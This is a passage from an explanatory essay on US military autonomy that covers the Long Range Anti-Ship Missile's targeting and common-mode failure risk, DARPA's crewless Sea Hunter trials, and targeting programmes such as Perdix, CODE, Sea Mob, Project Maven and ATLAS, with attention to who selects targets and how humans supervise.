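Gubrud would require an accountable person to make any decision that sensor data match the selected target, and would keep an encrypted record of that decision for inspectors. A missile meant to work without a data link cannot meet this requirement, which is consistent with his wish to ban this missile outright. Under the homing view, crews should fire only if the report is recent enough that another ship is unlikely to have taken the target's place. That is workable, but it makes the missile's classification depend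 on the crew's discipline and on the quality of distant surveillance, which DARPA wanted the missile to rely on less.

### The same mistake in every missile

In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, Scharre (2016) asked how much damage a failing weapon could do before a person corrected it, leaving aside the legal and moral questions. The damage depends on the weapon's explosive power, how many shots it carries, how fast and how far it can attack, and how long people need to notice and react.

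He then extends the sum to every weapon of the same type in use at once. Identical weapons run identical software, so a flaw in one is likely to exist in all. People also kill their own side and civilians by mistake, but they differ from one another, so Scharre thinks it extremely unlikely that thousands of them would make exactly the same error.

He imagines the same targeting fault in the HARM and the Harpy to separate this risk from the quality of the software. The HARM can hit a wrong object only if one is in its narrow view during its few minutes of flight, while the Harpy has hours to find one. Each weapon can strike only once, and a crew that learns of the fault can stop firing more, but it may not be able to recall a Harpy already in the air.

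The Long Range Anti-Ship Missile falls between them. At an assumed speed of 900 km/h, it would take about an hour to cover the 500 nautical miles that *Army of None* gives as its maximum range, though it spends part of that time following waypoints rather than looking for ships. One missile can hit at most one wrong ship, but crews can launch several at the same target, as they did with four in the March 2024 test. All of them could be in flight before anyone learned what the first had hit.

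If the library wrongly listed a common merchant radar as an enemy destroyer's, every missile with that library would have the same error. Four missiles attacking the same merchant ship would then look like four independent confirmations that it was a destroyer. The missiles in service may not all carry the same software, but if the fleet has only one approved version at a time, differences in software would give little protection.

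Scharre relies on the person who approves each attack to limit such failures in semi-autonomous weapons. That person can refuse the next launch, but only after learning that the previous one went wrong, which may take hours when the target is far beyond the horizon. Scharre probably also overestimates how much human operators vary. Crews who share the same training and look at the same display can repeat one another's mistakes. The British inquiry into the Tornado shot down in 2003 found that the Patriot crew had learned to trust a system whose criteria were wrong.

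His argument still has an advantage over the dispute about "select" because it applies however the missile is labelled. An error in the library would send a salvo to the wrong ship even if a person had carefully chosen the right one.

### How accurate "decide what to attack" is

This missile chooses its own target only in a limited sense. After it loses contact with the crew, its software determines which of several objects to hit, and no person checks the result. But in the one published test with several ships, people had chosen the target beforehand. Markoff's sentence fairly describes the last part of that flight. Because he left out that people had assigned the target, many readers will have imagined that the missile was free to choose among three ships.

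Public evidence does not establish that crews can send the missile after any ship of a given class, or that the missile can replace a missing assigned ship with the nearest match. The first capability would make it fully accurate to say that the missile chooses its own target, and the second would make it nearly accurate.

The most useful secret document would be the specification of the mission-planning software. If crews must enter a particular ship before launch, the official description is well supported. If they can launch after entering only a class of ship and an area, the missile *can* select targets in the directive's sense, and the Pentagon's label depends on a promise about how crews will use it. The flight software would show what the missile does if the destroyer has left, because it must contain instructions for what to do when it finds two equally good matches, or one good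 match in an unlikely place. The crews' tactical manual would give the oldest position report and the largest search area that they may accept. The missile's error rates, also secret, would help a commander decide whether to fire it near a ferry, but would not show whether a person had chosen the ship it was looking for.

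## Sea Hunter: a ship built to follow submarines without a crew

In October 2016, the Pentagon had one crewless submarine-hunting ship, Sea Hunter, although The New York Times wrote of such ships in the plural that month. Sea Hunter had been afloat for nine months. DARPA's *ACTUV “Sea Hunter” Prototype Transitions to Office of Naval Research* (2018) dates the first tests at sea of the ship's sensors and navigation software to that October.

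DARPA started the programme in 2010 under the name Anti-Submarine Warfare Continuous Trail Unmanned Vessel, or ACTUV. A "continuous trail" means staying close behind one submarine for weeks.

### Why DARPA wanted to follow submarines

A diesel-electric submarine charges its batteries by running its diesel engines at or near the surface, where they can draw in air. Underwater it runs on electric motors, which make very little noise. Navies search for submarines mainly by sound. Passive sonar listens for a submarine's machinery, so it works poorly against a quiet one. Active sonar sends out pulses and picks up the echoes, so it can find a silent submarine, but the submarine's crew can hear the pulses too.

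Government Executive's *Defense Christens First Robot Ghost Ship* (2016) reported that a modern diesel-electric submarine cost $200 million to $300 million, and that Iran had 17 and China had 53. It also described two incidents that had worried the Pentagon. In 2006 a Chinese submarine surfaced five miles from the aircraft carrier *Kitty Hawk*, and in October 2015 another trailed the carrier *Ronald Reagan* off Japan and simulated a missile attack on it.

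DARPA's Sea Hunter made no attempt to hide. According to DARPA's *Wanted* (2015), persistent trailing would limit a submarine's ability to surprise its enemy. A captain who hears sonar pulses overhead day after day has to assume that the other side knows where he is. In peacetime the ship would only follow the submarine. In a war it could guide warships or aircraft to the submarine to destroy it, according to The Diplomat's *US Navy's Anti-Submarine Drone Ship Sailed Autonomously From San Diego to Hawaii* (2019).

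A destroyer can also follow a submarine, but at much greater expense. *Work* (Pellerin, 2016) reports estimates from Robert Work, then deputy secretary of defense, of $700,000 a day for a destroyer and $15,000 to $20,000 a day for Sea Hunter once the Navy had several. A 70-day mission, the length DARPA designed the ship for, would therefore cost at most $1.4 million with Sea Hunter, compared with $49 million with a destroyer. The comparison favors Sea Hunter because it ignores a destroyer's ability to shoot down missiles, carry helicopters and sink the submarine. It also leaves out the cost of an escort ship with engineers on board, which Sea Hunter needed on its first ocean crossing.

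Sea Hunter's top speed is about 27 knots, which should be enough to keep up with a diesel-electric submarine. It can cover 10,000 nautical miles at 12 knots, which takes about 35 days, so on a 70-day mission it has to spend much of its time cruising slowly or waiting. This suits the job fairly well, since a submerged diesel-electric submarine usually moves slowly to save its batteries.

Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Unmanned surface vessel able to track quiet enemy submarines* (2010) reported a first DARPA contract of $2 million for QinetiQ. Northrop Grumman and SAIC also worked on concepts. DARPA expected proposals for a vessel that would sail mostly underwater, according to the U.S. Naval Institute's *Robot Ship Moves Through System Tests*, but SAIC proposed a trimaran, a narrow hull with an outrigger on each side. In August 2012, SAIC won the contract to design, build and test the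 ship for about $58 million. The company split in two the following year, and the part that kept the project took the name Leidos.

### How a trail was meant to work

Scott Littlefield, DARPA's manager for the programme, explained to reporters how people and software divide the work on 6 April 2016, the day before the ship's christening. The transcript is DARPA's *ACTUV Christening Embargoed Media Roundtable* (2016).

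Suppose a submarine leaves port and a patrol aircraft detects it with listening buoys. Sea Hunter is waiting at a point where an operator sent it. Its software planned the route there and steered around other ships on the way. After receiving the aircraft's report, the operator orders Sea Hunter to go to a second point and search.

From then on, the ship can carry out the mission without further orders. Naval Technology says its sonar is both active and passive, and can classify targets as well as detect them. Once the ship detects a submarine, Littlefield said, "then it would get into trail". He answered "Exactly" when a reporter asked whether the ship could sweep an area by itself and then report that it had found something.

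A person would set the type of target and the search area but would not have to approve a particular submarine before Sea Hunter followed it. If two submarines were in that area, the software would presumably choose which one to follow. This resembles target selection, except that the ship would only follow the submarine. A mistake would waste fuel and time, and might annoy an allied navy if the submarine was one of its own.

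Keeping track of a submarine is hard because it can turn, stop, or dive below a layer of water that bends sound away from the ship. The software has to predict where the submarine could go next and keep the ship close enough to find it again. In 2011 DARPA released a free computer game in which players trailed submarines with a simulated version of the ship, and DARPA collected the players' tactics. Carnegie Mellon University's National Robotics Engineering Center (NREC) built the path planner, which it says uses mission objectives and nautical charts.

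The ship would also have to obey the collision regulations throughout. When two powered vessels are crossing, the one that has the other on its starboard (right) side must give way, and the second vessel should hold its course and speed. Applying this rule is mostly a question of geometry, as Littlefield said, and radar can supply the positions. But a powered vessel normally has to give way to a sailing boat, so the software must also identify what kind of vessel it has met.

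Sea Hunter might not have long to determine this. In its 2015 call for better sensors, DARPA asked for cameras and lasers that could image ships 4 to 15 kilometres away. If Sea Hunter is chasing a submarine at 27 knots and a container ship approaches head-on at 20 knots, the two ships close 15 kilometres in about ten minutes and 4 kilometres in less than three.

People would receive the ship's reports through a satellite link and could order it to break off. The ship would change missions only on human command, according to Littlefield.

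Sea Hunter's collision-avoidance software could be a weakness when the ship is trailing a submarine. When a reporter asked what would stop an adversary from stealing the ship, Littlefield said the software would in effect make it run away from any vessel that came too close. A navy could exploit this to free its submarine by sending a few fishing boats to crowd Sea Hunter off course. Littlefield stressed that the ship was government property with sovereign immunity. Government Executive quoted him as calling an attack on it a "provocative act", but it would be much harder to call sailing uncomfortably close an attack.

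### Sailing: the tests on the substitute boat

Sea Hunter involved three kinds of autonomy: sailing without a crew, tracking a submarine and attacking it. Most of the tests that DARPA and Leidos published were of sailing.

Testing began with Pathfinder, a workboat about 40 feet long that had the same sensors and essentially the same software, while the full-size ship was under construction. Qualified ships' officers wrote encounters for the software to handle in the laboratory. The U.S. Naval Institute put the number of encounters at about 22,000, and Leidos reported about 26,000 simulation runs. In each test at sea, one other vessel met, crossed or overtook Pathfinder. Cargo Business News (2014) reported 101 such scenarios over 42 days, in which the software changed the boat's course and speed to keep it more than a kilometre from the other vessel.

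In January 2015, Leidos (2015) announced Pathfinder's first self-guided voyage, between Gulfport and Pascagoula in Mississippi. The U.S. Naval Institute describes a trip from Biloxi, next to Gulfport, to Pascagoula and back along a busy 35-mile route. The software had digital charts and the coordinates of the start and destination, and it steered around ships, buoys and shallow water. Observers were on board, but Dave Antanitus of Leidos said the software did all the navigating.

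Encounters with a single vessel are the easiest, because in a crowded strait, turning away from one ship can put the boat in front of another. The later tests were harder, judging by DARPA's dates for them.

| Date | Vessel | What the testers tried |
|---|---|---|
| By November 2014 | Workboat | 101 encounters with another vessel |
| January 2015 (announced) | Workboat | A self-guided coastal voyage |
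| September 2016 | Sea Hunter | Towing a device that lifts sensors into the air |
| From October 2016 | Sea Hunter | Sensors and navigation software |
| February to September 2017 | Sea Hunter | Three increasingly difficult tests of the collision regulations |
| August 2017 | Sea Hunter | Equipment for dealing with mines |
| Autumn 2018 | Sea Hunter | An ocean crossing to Hawaii |

DARPA wrote that Sea Hunter passed all three tests of the collision regulations "in operationally realistic scenarios". Its announcement does not give the number of other vessels or how close they came, so outsiders cannot tell how much traffic the ship can handle.

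Some limits of the ship's sensing were publicly known. In 2015 DARPA called radar a "90 percent solution" for detecting other ships and acknowledged that it was less suitable for telling a sailing boat from a powered one. Larger ships broadcast their position and type by radio, but many small boats do not. The regulations require a proper lookout "by sight and hearing", but the ship could not yet recognise bells or whistles when DARPA christened it. Littlefield's team had shown on a separate test platform that recognising them was technically feasible.

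### A ship that nobody was supposed to board

The builders launched Sea Hunter in Portland, Oregon, on 27 January 2016. DARPA's director, Arati Prabhakar, christened it there on 7 April. By then DARPA had spent between $22 million and $23 million on construction, close to its target of $20 million for later ships. Littlefield pointed out that that figure excludes design and software.

The programme started from the premise that no one would step aboard at any point in the ship's working life, according to Innovation Toronto's *Anti-Submarine Warfare (ASW) Continuous Trail Unmanned Vessel (ACTUV)*. The ship therefore had no bunks, galley or toilets. It also lacked handrails and a non-slip deck, partly because the Navy wanted it to be hard for an enemy to board, as Pressman (2019) reported in *‘A.I., Captain’* in Fortune. The first trips on the Columbia River showed the testers that they needed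 to get on board safely themselves. They added rails, an anti-skid coating and a small bolted-on cabin, additions that Rus Cook, who managed the project at Leidos, compared to "a roof rack on a Corvette".

Early trials had a qualified operator in the cabin who could take manual control. Littlefield compared this to Google's self-driving cars, which still had a person in the driver's seat after more than a million miles, and expected the arrangement to last "for a while". When the New York Times article appeared that October, testers were still working towards a ship that could sail without anyone on board.

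DARPA planned to hand the ship to the Office of Naval Research, the Navy's research agency, by the end of 2016, but it did not announce the handover until 30 January 2018.

### The voyage to Hawaii and back

According to Pressman, the Navy wanted an ocean crossing with "no human hands on" before it committed to larger crewless ships. In autumn 2018, Sea Hunter sailed from its base in San Diego to Pearl Harbor, Hawaii, arriving at the end of October, and then sailed back.

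Leidos' *Sea Hunter Reaches New Milestone for Autonomy* (2019) and Pressman both describe a round trip from San Diego. The Center for Public Integrity describes a voyage from Hawaii to California, which matches the return leg. The distances also agree, since the Center gives 2,500 miles (about 4,000 kilometres) for one leg and The Diplomat gives more than 8,300 kilometres for both.

One of Sea Hunter's two diesel engines shut down about 1,500 nautical miles out, in nine-foot swells. Fourteen support staff were following in an escort ship. Some of them, including Keith Crabtree, a Leidos systems engineer, crossed to Sea Hunter in an inflatable boat and traced the problem to a software setting. They had the ship running again in under an hour. Pressman adds that boarding it in those seas would have been nearly impossible without the handrails and deck coating.

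The return took ten days, without incident, at an average of just over nine knots. Leidos acknowledged "very short duration boardings" to check the electrical and propulsion systems during the round trip, but its announcement does not give the number of boardings or describe any repairs.

The voyage is good evidence that software can navigate a ship across an ocean. By Pressman's account, the systems for holding course and avoiding collisions worked as intended, although the open Pacific has far less traffic than the waters near a naval base, where a trail might begin. The evidence that the ship is reliable is much weaker, because the engine stopped after about six days at the ship's cruising speed of ten knots, less than a tenth of the 70-day mission. Sea Hunter has two separate sets of engines, shafts and gears, so it could probably have continued on one, but more slowly. During a trail,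 a fast submarine might have escaped before help arrived.

### Tracking: no submarine in DARPA's list of tests

Sea Hunter was built to follow submarines, but DARPA's 2018 announcement does not mention a test in which the ship found or followed one. The listed tests cover navigation, the collision regulations, a towed device and mine equipment.

Littlefield told reporters in April 2016 that DARPA had not yet arranged a submarine for the ship to practise on. The US Navy has no diesel-electric submarines, so he said DARPA could either ask a foreign navy for one or use an American nuclear submarine with limits on its speed. Using the nuclear submarine would have been easier to organise but less realistic, because it sounds different and does not rely on batteries that run down. The day after his briefing, Prabhakar listed "learning how to trail" a very quiet submarine among the first things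 DARPA and the Navy might try during the next two years.

The Diplomat writes that the trials included "tracking a submarine from 1 kilometer away", but it names no source. The substitute boat also kept one kilometre from other vessels in the collision tests of 2014. The claim may have begun as a garbled account of those tests, though this is a guess.

Navies usually keep the results of sonar tests against submarines secret, so the Navy may have run such a test without disclosing it. Even so, the newspaper described stalking submarines over thousands of miles as something the ships did, when in October 2016 DARPA only hoped Sea Hunter would do it. The Hawaii voyage two years later showed that the ship could cover the distance, but it wasn't following anything on that trip.

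### "Not joy-sticking"

Littlefield told reporters that DARPA wanted a ship that could carry out complicated missions under what he called sparse supervisory control. "That means that there's still a human being in control," he said, "but the human being is not joy-sticking the vessel around."

Press reports included different parts of this remark. Dillow (2016), in *Inside the Navy’s New Autonomous Sub-Hunting Warship*, quoted both halves but also wrote that the ship could search "without a human crew or even direct human intervention". Stewart (2016), reporting for Reuters, described a ship that could cruise for two or three months without "anyone controlling it remotely". This phrase is accurate if "controlling" means steering, but readers could easily take it to mean nobody was in charge.

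The official descriptions consistently included human oversight. The christening programme lists the ship as "Autonomous under Human Supervision, or Teleoperated" (DARPA, 2016), meaning an operator could also steer it remotely. In the press release for the ceremony (DARPA, 2016), Littlefield said sailors would still be "deciding how, when and where" to use the ship.

| Task | Who does it |
|---|---|
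| Choose the mission and the search area | A person |
| Plan the route and avoid other ships | Software |
| Talk to another ship's crew by radio | A person, through the satellite link |
| Detect a submarine and begin to follow it | Software, by design |
| Change the mission | A person |

Officers on nearby ships often agree by radio how to pass each other. Littlefield's team chose to patch these calls through to the remote operator rather than build an artificial voice like Apple's Siri, so Sea Hunter still relies on people ashore to talk to other ships.

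The operator was *on* the loop, because the ship could start trailing a submarine without waiting for approval. Government Executive, however, wrote that the operator "stays in the loop".

How closely operators would supervise the ship depends on details Littlefield left open. He did not say how many ships one operator might watch or how often the operator would check on them. The tests were also meant to help settle whether operators should sit ashore or on a nearby warship. He also did not explain what the ship should do if the satellite link failed during a trail. It could keep following the submarine and report later, or break off and wait. Continuing would carry little danger because the ship is unarmed, but nobody would be supervising the chase.

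### Attacking: talk of weapons, and none on board

Sea Hunter carried no weapons in its trials or on its voyage to Hawaii. It was therefore less independent in using force than the Navy's CAPTOR mine, which could release a torpedo at a submarine without anyone's approval.

At the christening, Work raised the possibility of arming the ship one day. He said there was "no reason to be afraid of a ship like this" and assured reporters that humans would make any decision to use "offensive lethal force", as Stewart paraphrased him. That wording leaves room for a defensive gun that fires automatically, such as the Phalanx.

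In 2019, Robert Brizzolara, who managed the programme at the Office of Naval Research, told the Center for Public Integrity that the Navy would pass the ship the following year to Naval Sea Systems Command, which designs and buys its ships. Engineers there could work out how it might be armed and used in combat. The Center noted that the Navy had not decided how to arm it, but that attacking a submarine from the surface typically takes torpedoes as well as sonar. Brizzolara also planned to give commanders "a body of evidence" that the ship would do the right thing at the right time. If the evidence did not convince them, it would at least guide further tests.

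Arming the ship with a torpedo would have brought it under the Pentagon's 2012 directive. As with a missile, whether it needed senior review would then have depended on whether an operator had to select each submarine or the software could attack any submarine it found in an area.

The hardest case is when the ship loses its communications link. The Center reported that commanders fear jamming and cyberattacks, and argued that if a crewless ship loses contact, its weapons must either act on their own or be useless. The directive also allows a third possibility, which the Center left out, in which the ship finishes an attack on a submarine that an operator had already selected. This could work well for a ship designed for continuous trailing, because the operator might select the submarine days before the link failed.

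It would work only if the ship followed the submarine without a break. If the ship lost the submarine for an hour and then picked up a similar sound nearby, its software would have to judge whether it was the same submarine. The Long Range Anti-Ship Missile has a similar problem when a sister ship takes the place of its assigned destroyer. The problem is worse underwater because the ship cannot take a picture of the submarine to check.

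### After Sea Hunter

Submarine-hunting soon became one of several possible jobs for the ship. Littlefield had said in 2016 that the Navy did not want "a one-trick pony" and that he thought of the ship as a truck for many kinds of equipment. The War Zone's *Navy’s Sea Hunter Drone Ship Is Getting A New Owner, New Abilities* (2018) reported that the Navy was still exploring uses for it, including hunting mines and relaying communications. The War Zone's *Navy’s Sea Hunter Drone Ship Has Sailed Autonomously To Hawaii And Back* (2019) also listed electronic warfare and acting as a decoy to protect other ships.

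Those jobs need a cheap ship that can cross an ocean by itself, which is the part of the design that the tests had supported best. The ship does not have to hold sonar contact with a quiet submarine for weeks.

The Navy had ordered a second ship, Seahawk, from Leidos in December 2017. Leidos built it in Mississippi with changes based on the first ship and delivered it in April 2021. In April 2019 the Navy asked industry for designs of medium and large crewless ships, the largest up to 300 feet long. Rear Admiral Ronald Boxall told Pressman that the Navy was looking for "the most lethality per dollar". It wanted the medium ships mainly for reconnaissance and electronic warfare, and the large ones to carry missiles.

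Sea Hunter's engine had stopped on the way to Hawaii, and Congress worried that the large ships would have the same problem. Before the Navy could buy them, it had to show that their engines and generators could run for 30 days without maintenance.

Missile launches came from other vessels. In September 2021 the Pentagon released a video of Ranger, a converted commercial supply ship, launching an SM-6 missile from a container-sized launcher on its deck, but did not explain who had chosen the target or given the order to fire. The launch alone is little evidence of autonomy, because people elsewhere can find the target and fire the ship's missile remotely. In an October 2023 test off the Arabian Peninsula, a small crewless speedboat hit a target boat with a miniature missile. The Navy said an operator ashore made the decision to attack.

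In May 2022 the Navy set up a division in San Diego to operate its crewless ships. Sea Hunter and Seahawk took part in that summer's RIMPAC exercise near Hawaii, then crossed the Pacific with two converted supply ships and reached Japan in September 2023. In 2016 Work had hoped to see crewless flotillas in the western Pacific within five years, but it took a little over seven.

In 2025 the Navy changed its plans again, replacing its separate programmes for medium and large ships with one for a simpler vessel that carries its weapons and sensors in shipping containers. DARPA, meanwhile, returned to the idea of a ship that nobody boards at sea. In August 2025 it christened Defiant, a 180-foot vessel with no accommodation for a crew, designed to sail for months and keep working after some of its equipment fails.

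## Other targeting systems under test by 2019

Sea Hunter could cross an ocean without a crew, but it was unarmed. Most of the other systems the Pentagon was testing in the late 2010s also performed only part of an attack. Press accounts often merged three functions that engineers can develop separately: moving as a group, recognising objects and releasing a weapon. Machines that move as a group share information and divide up positions or tasks. Recognition software labels a shape in a picture or a radar signal as, say, a truck or a man with a rifle. For example, drones can keep formation without recognising anything on the ground, and a camera that recognises a truck may have no connection to a gun.

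| System | Test or event | Moved as a group | Recognised objects | Released a weapon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camp Edwards drone | August 2016, one drone | No | Yes, armed men | No, it was unarmed |
| Perdix | October 2016, 103 drones | Yes | Not reported | Not reported |
| CODE | 2018 and February 2019, up to six real drones at a time | Yes | Virtual targets in 2019 | Only in simulation |
| Sea Mob | October 2018, about six boats | Yes | Partly developed | Not reported |
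| Project Maven | Under way by 2018 | No | Yes, in video and satellite images | No |
| ATLAS | August to October 2020, 44 soldiers | No | Yes | Not in these trials, and only a soldier could fire |
| Joint Air-to-Ground Missile | 2019 request to buy 1,051 | Not reported | Reportedly, vehicles | It is itself the weapon |

### Moving as a group

In October 2016, three F/A-18s released 103 small drones called Perdix over China Lake, California. The jets ejected them from flare dispensers while flying at six-tenths of the speed of sound. Each drone had a wingspan of 30 centimetres and weighed 290 grams, according to The Engineer's *US deploys biggest ever micro drone swarm*. Engineering students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) had designed the drone, and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory began adapting it for military use in 2013.

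Software decided where each Perdix drone flew in relation to the others. The swarm had no leader, and the drones adjusted when one joined or dropped out, which the Department of Defense called "self-healing". William Roper, who ran the Pentagon's Strategic Capabilities Office, described the drones as "a collective organism, sharing one distributed brain". His description sounds more alarming than the behaviours the Pentagon listed, which were making decisions collectively, flying in formation and coping with losses. The announcement does not mention recognising targets or carrying weapons. Roper's office hoped to have companies build Perdix in batches of up to 1,000 and to persuade the military services to adopt it, but it is unclear whether either plan succeeded.

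Through CODE (Collaborative Operations in Denied Environment), DARPA wanted to develop software that would let groups of existing drones find, identify and engage targets "under established rules of engagement" (DARPA, 2016). Teams led by Lockheed Martin and Raytheon flew early versions at China Lake on a drone called the Tigershark. The software controlled the drone's direction, altitude, speed and sensors during those flights, according to DARPA (2018).

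CODE was meant to let drones that had lost contact with their operators keep sharing information and respond together to threats or targets that appeared on the way. Until then, a drone that lost contact went back to its last programmed mission.

DARPA tested its CODE system for three weeks in 2018 at Yuma Proving Ground in Arizona, using up to six real drones and 24 virtual ones as stand-ins for strike aircraft. A human commander gave the drones objectives. With communications and satellite navigation cut off, they searched for targets and engaged them, including "pop-up" targets that were not in the plan. DARPA's *CODE Demonstrates Autonomy and Collaboration with Minimal Human Commands* (2018) says that simulated air defences protected the targets, and does not mention live weapons.

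The final demonstration, in February 2019, had four runs with six Tigersharks and up to 14 virtual aircraft. The targets were also virtual, so the runs showed how the drones cooperated but gave little evidence of whether they could recognise a real missile launcher under a net. DARPA (2019) acknowledged that the Tigersharks had about a tenth of the speed and performance of the aircraft it planned to equip.

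In these tests, the pop-up targets bear most directly on the question of who selects a target. An armed drone that lost contact, found a launcher nobody knew about and attacked it would break the directive's rule on failed data links, unless an operator had already selected the launcher as part of a specific group. DARPA did not say who had approved attacks on pop-up targets in the simulation. CODE did not need the senior review because it was an experiment, but a service that wanted the same behaviour in armed drones would probably have needed it.

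DARPA planned to transfer CODE in 2019 to Naval Air Systems Command (NAVAIR), which develops and buys the Navy's aircraft. Engineers there offered to help the other services use it. The command was still testing broadly similar software in December 2025, when it demonstrated crewed and crewless aircraft working together off California. NAVAIR (2026) names Shield AI as the lead integrator. The software in that demonstration may or may not be based on CODE.

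Sea Mob, a Marine Corps programme, tested uncrewed boats that were eventually supposed to carry guns. In October 2018, about half a dozen 35-foot inflatable boats manoeuvred off Wallops Island, Virginia. Software worked the throttles, and the boats communicated with one another and moved into position by themselves. From those positions, .50-calibre machine guns strapped to their bows could "in theory" protect troops landing on a beach, the Center for Public Integrity reported. Its account does not describe any shooting.

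The Center wrote that the test was meant to show that boats could soon make lethal assaults "without a direct human hand at the helm". That phrase is accurate about steering but doesn't specify who would fire once a boat was in firing position.

Sea Mob also had a recognition system, which grew out of work on Mars rovers. Engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory arranged six cameras around a mast and wrote software that compared their pictures with a library of scenes at sea, including ships. The Navy first tried the system on a single vessel in 2009. In 2014, on the James River in Virginia, five boats surrounded others that their software had classed as hostile. The system was originally defensive, meant to stop attacks like the one in 2000, when two men in a boat full of explosives killed 17 sailors on the destroyer *Cole*. Roper's office later sped up the work and directed it towards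 offensive uses.

A source told the Center that by 2019 the software was moving from identifying ships to judging from their movements whether they were friendly or threatening. This is harder than telling a destroyer from a ferry, because a fisherman racing home ahead of a storm may move much like an attacker, and comparing their boats with a library of outlines would not distinguish the two. Judging threats also brings the software closer to selecting targets, because a boat labelled "threatening" is already a candidate for attack.

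The Marine Corps and the head of the Office of Naval Research declined to discuss Sea Mob. According to the Center's sources, engineers were adapting its control system for aerial drones and Army vehicles. The fate of the armed boats is unclear.

### Recognising people and vehicles

The New York Times article opened with a DARPA test in August 2016 at Camp Edwards, a military training area on Cape Cod in Massachusetts. A small, unarmed drone with six rotors, a model sold on Amazon, searched a replica of a Middle Eastern village for armed men. People chose where it would go and what it would look for. Software then planned the flight and picked out about half a dozen men carrying replica Kalashnikovs, while engineers watched the video.

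The drone followed moving cars and found men hiding along walls. It correctly treated a photographer as harmless, although he was crouching and pointing a camera at it. But on one pass it had trouble distinguishing a minaret from an armed man. Rosenberg and Markoff do not report how many identifications were right or wrong, so the test shows that the software could sometimes work, but not how often it failed.

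Even a low error rate matters when most people in view are unarmed. Suppose a drone flags 95 per cent of armed men and wrongly flags 5 per cent of everyone else. In a village with six gunmen and 200 other people, it would flag about six gunmen and ten of the others. Soldiers can check a scout drone's false alarms, but an armed drone acting by itself would kill those ten people.

DARPA was developing the software for scouting and other work with small units of soldiers or Marines. Rosenberg and Markoff wrote that arming such a drone would be easy, but that making its behaviour both predictable and flexible would be difficult. They were probably right about how easy the hardware would be. The publicity around the test does not show what became of the test drone.

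In 2015, teams from Microsoft and Google reported error rates below 5 per cent on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures, compared with 5.1 per cent for people. Robert Work told the Center that the result helped convince Pentagon officials that machines could be better than humans at detecting objects. Fei-Fei Li, who created ImageNet, stressed that the result applied to one task and one set of pictures. An enemy also has every reason to look for ways to fool military image-recognition software. In a 2018 experiment, researchers stuck small black-and-white stickers on stop signs, and image-recognition software failed to recognise the signs 85 per cent of the time.

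Project Maven was the Pentagon's best-known attempt to use this kind of software. It identified and tracked objects in drone video and satellite images, work that otherwise took analysts hours at a screen. Maven did not fire weapons or fly aircraft. People decided what to do with the objects it marked, some of which could become targets.

That possibility led about 4,000 employees of Google, which was working on the project, to sign a petition in April 2018 demanding that the company withdraw. In June, Google said it would not renew its contract and promised not to work on other systems that could be directly used in weapons, according to a later article by the Center for Public Integrity. The employees had a point, because finding a target is a necessary part of attacking it. But Maven was not an autonomous weapon, since a person still had to choose the target and somebody else had to strike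 it.

Maven continued after Google left. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite pictures, later took over much of it. The software company Palantir built the Maven Smart System, which American commanders use to manage information about targets.

### ATLAS and the notice that alarmed the Pentagon

In February 2019 the US Army invited companies and universities to submit ideas for the Advanced Targeting and Lethality Automated System (ATLAS), a new aiming aid for tanks and other armoured vehicles. Inside Defense reported that the Army wanted its vehicles to "acquire, identify, and engage targets" at least three times faster than crews could by hand, and that it had arranged to meet companies at Fort Belvoir, Virginia, on 12 and 13 March. The Army's invitation also referred to "autonomous target acquisition technology", according to Defense Daily's *Army Holding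 Industry Day In March For New Autonomous Weapon Targeting Program*.

Lieutenant General John Shanahan, head of the Pentagon's new Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, contacted the Army within hours of the notice's appearance to try to prevent the "firestorm" of bad publicity he feared. The Army had apparently not told his centre about ATLAS, and someone outside his staff had seen the notice online and warned them.

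On 26 February 2019, Quartz published an article headlined "The US Army Wants to Turn Tanks Into AI-Powered Killing Machines" (Rohrlich, 2019). The computer scientist Stuart Russell saw the project as a step towards lethal autonomous weapons. He told Breaking Defense that acquiring, identifying and engaging targets was "essentially the UN definition of lethal autonomy". The Army said in the Quartz article that it wanted to help soldiers, not replace them.

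Breaking Defense blamed much of the alarm on military jargon. The services call a better infrared sensor a "lethality" upgrade, and officers may use "engage" for anything from destroying a target to drinking tea with a tribal elder. This explains how the Army's engineers could write the notice without realizing how it sounded. It is a weaker excuse for the Army as a whole, because the Pentagon's directive uses "engage" to mean attack in its definition of an autonomous weapon.

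Past experience also gave people reason to worry. In 2007 the military sent SWORDS, a small tracked robot with a machine gun, to Iraq, but ended the programme after the robot began moving its gun unpredictably. Defense One's *US Military Changing ‘Killing Machine’ Robo-tank Program After Controversy* (2019) mentioned this while reporting the Army's response to the Quartz article. One Army official told Defense One that the ability to identify and engage targets did not mean "we're putting the machine in a position to kill anybody". Another said that the Office of the Secretary of Defense had "suggested" changing the notice. The Army was also drafting talking points.

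#### The paragraph the Army added

Quartz's *When is a killer robot tank not a killer robot tank?* printed the new text in full. In it the Army stated that all autonomous and semi-autonomous functions in weapons, including those on crewed vehicles, remained subject to the 2012 directive, and that the notice did not change policy. The Army would also check that every use of machine learning in the programme met the Pentagon's legal and ethical standards.

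The paragraph did not commit the Army to having a soldier fire the gun, because the directive does not require this. Defense One overstated the protection when it wrote that the directive gives humans a veto over armed robots, apart from limited exceptions. The Army changed the wording of the notice but not the programme. The Army's real assurance about ATLAS came from the engineers, who told reporters how the controls would work.

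#### What the crew would do

The engineers in Breaking Defense's *ATLAS* (2019) said the software would search sensor pictures and give the crew a list of "objects of interest". The crew could add objects, delete them or switch the system off. When a crew member chose an object, ATLAS would turn the gun towards it. The gunner would then look through the sights, decide whether the object was hostile and press a palm switch to fire. Bob Stephan, the project officer, said the firing pin would "never get to the weapon" unless the gunner pressed the switch.

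In ATLAS, software would detect targets, partly classify them and aim the weapon, while a person would select the target, authorise the attack and fire. This division of labour is the clearest among the seven systems and puts ATLAS well inside the semi-autonomous category.

Russell objected that the Army could easily remove the approval step later, for instance by having a small motor press the switch. This is true, but it applies to most weapons with electric controls. He also objected that the system invited automation bias, the habit of accepting whatever a computer suggests. A gunner under fire might shoot at the first item on the list without looking through the sights, so a human would still press the palm switch but exercise little judgment. The Patriot crew that shot down a British Tornado in 2003 made this kind of mistake.

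Paul Scharre thought the design of the screen could affect whether soldiers chose to shoot. Bright red cross-hairs around an object would encourage them to shoot, while a yellow outline, together with training that held soldiers responsible for wrongful deaths, would encourage caution. The Army's main safeguard was to involve the crew at several points instead of only at the end. That should help if the crew has enough time at each point, but the purpose of ATLAS was to save time.

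#### From one shot to a list of five

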